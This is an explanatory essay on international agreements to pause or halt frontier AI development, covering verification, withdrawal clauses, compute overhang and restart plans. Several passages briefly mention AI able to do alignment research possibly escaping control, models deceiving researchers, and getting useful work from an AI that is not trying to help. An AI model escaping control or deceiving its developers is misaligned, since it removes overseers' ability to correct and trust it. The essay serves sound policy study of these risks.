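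The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors didn't prevent cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators from the treaty's own organization later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after the country joined. The convention still achieved a lot, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Such a treaty can be well worth having even if it only makes cheating rarer and smaller. A long AI halt needs to do more, because a small covert project may eventually be enough to build the AI that the halt is meant to prevent.

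### What divides the two sides

The disagreement is narrower than the two plans suggest. Lifland would accept either Plan A or a MIRI-style halt as the result of negotiations with China. The AI Futures Project regards the halt as a serious proposal that might even be better. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) groups both plans with similar ones as a global pause "hopefully lasting decades". People would use the pause to work on alignment or human intelligence, or to strengthen it until it could last indefinitely.

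The appeal of a long halt depends partly on how much progress continues despite a research ban. A coalition could learn something about this in the first few years. If monitored training runs and leaked methods suggested that the computing power needed to reach a given capability was still falling threefold a year, few people could expect the halt to last thirty years. If it fell only 10% a year, MIRI's position would look much stronger. The coalition would still not know what covert projects had discovered and kept secret.

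How long a halt can last also depends on the least compute that dangerous AI could ever need. Algorithmic progress can't lower the requirement forever, and if it stops while the requirement is still far above what anyone can hide, a halt could last indefinitely. The human brain suggests that the minimum may be low. A common estimate of the brain's processing is about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of one H100, although published estimates differ by factors of thousands. At that speed, thirty years of human experience amount to about 10^24 operations, which is MIRI's limit and would take 100 H100s nine months. The comparison leaves out everything that evolution contributed before birth, and nobody knows how to write an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. Still, it gives little reason to expect that the minimum will be high enough for a halt to last indefinitely.

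The third question is how long safety research takes and whether stronger AI must help with it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* includes a guess that making alignment reliable might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. If so, thirty years with only today's models would not be nearly enough, and a plan that never develops stronger AI would fail however well it was enforced. According to the post, findings about weak models also may not carry over to strong ones. For example, a long slowdown before the invention of the Transformer would have produced a lot of safety research that nobody could use.

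MIRI's supporters can reply that the field is still tiny and could grow enormously in thirty years, and that AI able to do alignment research may also be able to escape control. Some of them would use the time to make people more intelligent. In the AI Futures Project's comments, one of Plan A's authors thought it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence substantially in under 30 years, and very unlikely even in 60. Producing a small number of exceptionally able researchers might take less time, but they might also build superintelligence faster.

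The Plan A post offers personal guesses about how much a slowdown would help. It puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a simple ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 95% with a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A. On these numbers, how researchers spend the ten years matters more than having them at all. However, the 95% assumes that everything goes roughly as in the scenario, and the post gives the deal only even odds of getting through ten years in good condition.

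## How a time-limited pause ends

Governments that agree to pause AI development for a few years also have to agree on how to resume it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in eight earlier agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave, and a few also set an end date.

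Drafters could leave out withdrawal terms, but that would mostly lead to legal disputes. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can generally leave an agreement without such terms only if every other member consents, or if the members evidently meant to allow withdrawal. It can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement got a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

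### Dates, tests and withdrawals

Finke judges possible exits by four criteria, ranked in the following order. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the dangers have shrunk. Sovereignty is how much freedom each government keeps. Verifiability is how easily states can agree that the condition holds, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before. The ratings below are one researcher's judgment.

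| Reason for ending or relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Existing AI causes no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety and preparedness improve | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

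The simplest way to end a pause is to set a date when member countries vote on whether to renew it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. But that date could come too late or too early, because researchers might learn how to make stronger AI safe within two years or still not know after ten.

A panel of experts could judge safety instead, if governments agreed on what to ask it. The broadest question is how likely unrestricted AI development is to cause a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. A government might accept the panel's answer and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking, or care more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI. If it had to follow the panel anyway, it would give up some sovereignty.

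Narrower tests leave less to argue about, but developers can pass them with models that aren't safe. In one case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a coalition had resumed development because of the first result, the public challenge would have shown within a week that the decision was a mistake.

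Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting MIRI's proposed halt, including a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, an expert consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of AI. The next systems would then come from a single, globally monitored project. These conditions are more convincing than a fixed end date, but the first could hardly be met during a three-year pause.

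Counting the harm that existing AI does is easier. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents deliberately, and a few quiet years with today's models wouldn't show that stronger ones were safe.

### Five years, then conditions

Finke recommends combining a time limit with conditions for resuming development. The agreement would run for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

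The idea of settling some terms later comes from the ozone treaties. In 1985, governments didn't know enough to commit to particular cuts, so they signed a convention that mainly promised research, and added binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI is developing too fast for research to come first, so Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later. The delay would also let the new organization see how safety research progresses under the restrictions.

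A time-limited pause is vulnerable to disagreement among its members. An extension needs their agreement, so the United States or China could end the pause by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing more time. If the limit instead stayed in place until both agreed to raise it, whichever government preferred the pause could prolong it alone. A government that felt trapped by that rule would probably withdraw. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members approve the next phase, but it is hard to imagine a subset that excluded the United States or China.

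Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might be much safer than the current race but still too short. They would prepare for a long halt, because leaders can end it early if it proves unnecessary.

### Four months' notice

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. A member that gives notice the day construction starts should be free to restart before the outsider can overtake it. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data center is 12 months, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

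This reasoning assumes a high limit, roughly what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could reach the limit with only a thousand H100s running for four weeks, and might fit them in an existing building. The same reasoning would then support a notice period of only weeks, giving the other members little time to respond. MIRI's draft instead requires 12 months' notice.

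An announced withdrawal is much less dangerous to the remaining states than secret cheating. In Gan's example, the follower needs 5.74 months to catch up if it starts two years into the pause. If it gave four months' notice and respected the notice period, the leader would have nearly ten months from the announcement before the follower caught up.

Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI, because states have argued bitterly over such clauses before. Many governments still don't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China would probably insist on a withdrawal clause anyway.

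### What builds up during a pause

An overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly once states lift a limit, because chips or methods improved in the meantime. Part of it exists on the first day of the pause. A company with a million H100s could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month, so if states imposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP and then dropped it, the largest run could grow a thousandfold almost at once. Capability would jump by less than that, because the best models from before the pause were already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP.

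The rest accumulates with time. The table shows what could build up over three years if, each year, the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold and algorithms became six times as efficient. It also includes some slower cases. All the figures are illustrative.

| During a three-year pause | Chips | Efficiency of algorithms | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and research continue as now | 16-fold | 216-fold | 3,400-fold |
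| Chips continue, research at half speed | 16-fold | 15-fold | 230-fold |
| No new chips, research at half speed | No growth | 15-fold | 15-fold |
| No new chips, a ban leaves 10% of research effort | No growth | 5-fold | 5-fold |

The growth in the first row would also have happened without a pause. The worry is that developers could use three years of that growth in a few months.

Unused algorithms are harder to limit than unused chips, and a developer can start using a published algorithm the day the agreement ends. Few unused algorithms accumulate under a research ban, but many do under Plan A because companies publish even the methods that regulators ban.

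Other inputs don't build up during a pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that a company learns from each large training run how to do the next one. A run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up further research, and a pause interrupts all of this. After a pause, progress might therefore catch up to where it would have been, or it might only resume at its old speed from where it stopped. According to the essay, the likely outcome is somewhere in between.

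People also exaggerate how fast chips improve. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined Nvidia releasing three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. The same money would buy only 2.2 times as much at the 1.3-fold yearly improvement that Barnett cites. Most of the 16-fold growth in the table comes from companies buying more chips, which a coalition can prevent.

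### Does a short pause make the race worse?

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 account of a debate among people worried about AI, gives the case against a six-month pause. When the pause ends, everyone is roughly where they started, except that developers can now make several months of progress in one jump. If China kept going, it would also have caught up. The pause gives alignment researchers more time, but companies probably need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway.

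A joint pause of several years avoids some of this, but not the jump. Suppose a company's research capacity doubles every year, and it pauses research for the whole of the second year while its chips keep accumulating. It then reaches a milestone due at the end of year three only four months late, and one due at the end of year five one month late. The two years of progress that would have followed the start of the pause take 16 months once work resumes. If capacity had not grown during the pause, every later milestone would be a full year late and progress would be no faster than before.

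Whether the faster restart is dangerous depends on how risk accumulates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that faces one risk for each month it holds a given AI model and another for each step of progress. A pause adds months with the current model, but if compute has grown in the meantime, the lab then spends fewer months at each later level. In the paper's example, these effects cancel out for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the total risk. An earlier pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it, because the overhang shortens the time spent at later levels. This result assumes that a step is equally risky however fast the lab takes it. If hurrying makes mistakes more likely, which seems plausible when researchers have less time to test each model, the catch-up could increase the risk.

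Davidson's objection to accumulating chips matters most if the risk was already fairly low before the pause. Suppose it was 10%, because a shortage of chips would have kept AI from rapidly improving itself. A pause that ended with enormous numbers of chips could then cause the rapid self-improvement it was meant to prevent.

There are few historical examples of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catching up. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose very fast for two years. The Second World War had interrupted record attempts while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, which were eventually used in cars too. Even after the fast rise, the record didn't quite return to its old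 trend.

AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift bans completely. Biologists stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed the following year under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Investors and talented people also leave a field that might stay restricted. A ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs. AI is a large part of the market for advanced chips, whereas record-breaking cars had no effect on the market for jet engines. Demand for chips would fall less under a pause that leaves existing models running, because companies would still buy chips to serve their customers.

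The coalition could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit gradually. If it tripled the limit every six months, going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would take a little over three years, and developers could test each generation before training the next. It would also have to release new algorithms gradually, perhaps by adding them to MIRI's list of approved methods one at a time. Otherwise a single change in the rules could have the same effect as several increases in the limit.

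But a gradual restart works only while the agreement holds. Inspectors would have to stay for those three years, and both governments would have to resist going faster. If the agreement collapsed, only a cap on chips or research imposed beforehand would limit the jump, so a cap on chip production is worth having even if the coalition also plans a gradual restart.

### What a few years would have to achieve

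Waiting carries risks apart from those of the restart. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. He thinks that without AI, there is a better than even chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. Spread evenly over the century, a 50% chance is about 0.7% a year, or 3.4% over five years. A five-year pause would then have to lower the risk from AI from 20% to about 17% to offset the risk of waiting.

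That requirement is modest and probably overstates the harm from waiting, since Alexander expects the other dangers to take generations. But it leaves out the economic benefits that people would give up, and it assumes the pause ends well. If there is a one-in-three chance that the pause collapses into a worse race with a 30% risk of disaster, a successful pause would have to lower the risk to about 11%. Preventing a chaotic restart is therefore worth nearly as much as a good deal of safety research.

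Even supporters don't expect the time gained by a pause to remove the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan happens, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. He calls this Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse.

One of the main disagreements is whether researchers could use a pause well without stronger models. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She said that before such models existed, theorists had produced ideas that were wrong and led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of that early work was right and had described something like the direction the field later took. Both were judging the same few books and papers, so the exchange didn't settle much.

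Some evidence suggests that weak models can be enough for safety research. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used tiny artificial networks to study how a model stores many concepts in a small space. Finke reports that most researchers who study the inner workings of AI now use the approach this work helped establish. But nobody has shown that the approach can make a frontier model safe, and some problems may appear only in models that are good enough at planning or deception.

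A pause now would also leave researchers with far better models than the ones Belrose worried they would be stuck with. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that today's models already speed up AI research considerably, and these models could presumably help with safety research too. MIRI's draft would let researchers keep studying them, but its limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would rule out some experiments.

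Scher and colleagues doubt that waiting for stronger models would solve the problem. The first AI systems able to do alignment research may not be good enough to solve it quickly, and better ones are more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to be confident that the AI was trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of it if it wasn't. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful, but it doesn't think everything has to happen at once. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's description of the best kind of halt, in which the world stops for several years, plans a safe path and then resumes.

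It seems reasonable to set a goal short of solving alignment for a pause of three to five years. Researchers could use existing models to test whether methods that work on one generation keep working on the next. Governments could build the verification tools they lack and agree on the tests a new model must pass. These results would make a restart safer even if alignment remained unsolved, and they would show whether an extension was likely to help.

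### Getting ready for the restart

Finke expects AI developers who are confident that governments won't renew a pause agreement to spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. They could order chips, assemble training data and write the code for their first large run without exceeding the limit. Chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, and large data centers take 4 to 12 months to build, so much of the rush would probably come in the final year.

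A known end date also gives investors less reason to leave a field that will reopen in 2031, and researchers less reason to change careers. Such departures usually help prevent an overhang. The vote on renewal would give companies an occasion to lobby, and those that had just built expensive data centers would lobby hardest.

An uncertain end discourages some of this, because nobody wants to pay for a building that may stand empty for years. But if the end depends on a safety test, companies will work on passing it, whether or not that makes their models safer. Finke adds that people who want the pause to continue have a reason to make sure nobody passes.

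The coalition could make preparation less rewarding by announcing that the first increase in allowed compute after the pause will be small. A company gains little from assembling a million new chips if it is allowed to use only three times as much compute as before. Capping chip production until the pause ends would also help, as would requiring companies to register new data centers before construction starts.

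The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons, which delayed Japan's construction of a larger ship but not its design. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed two years later. Its navy had already started designing the Yamato, at almost twice the limit, but did not begin building it until November 1937. An AI developer that had spent a pause on its designs would need far less time to build a system than Japan's navy needed for the Yamato.
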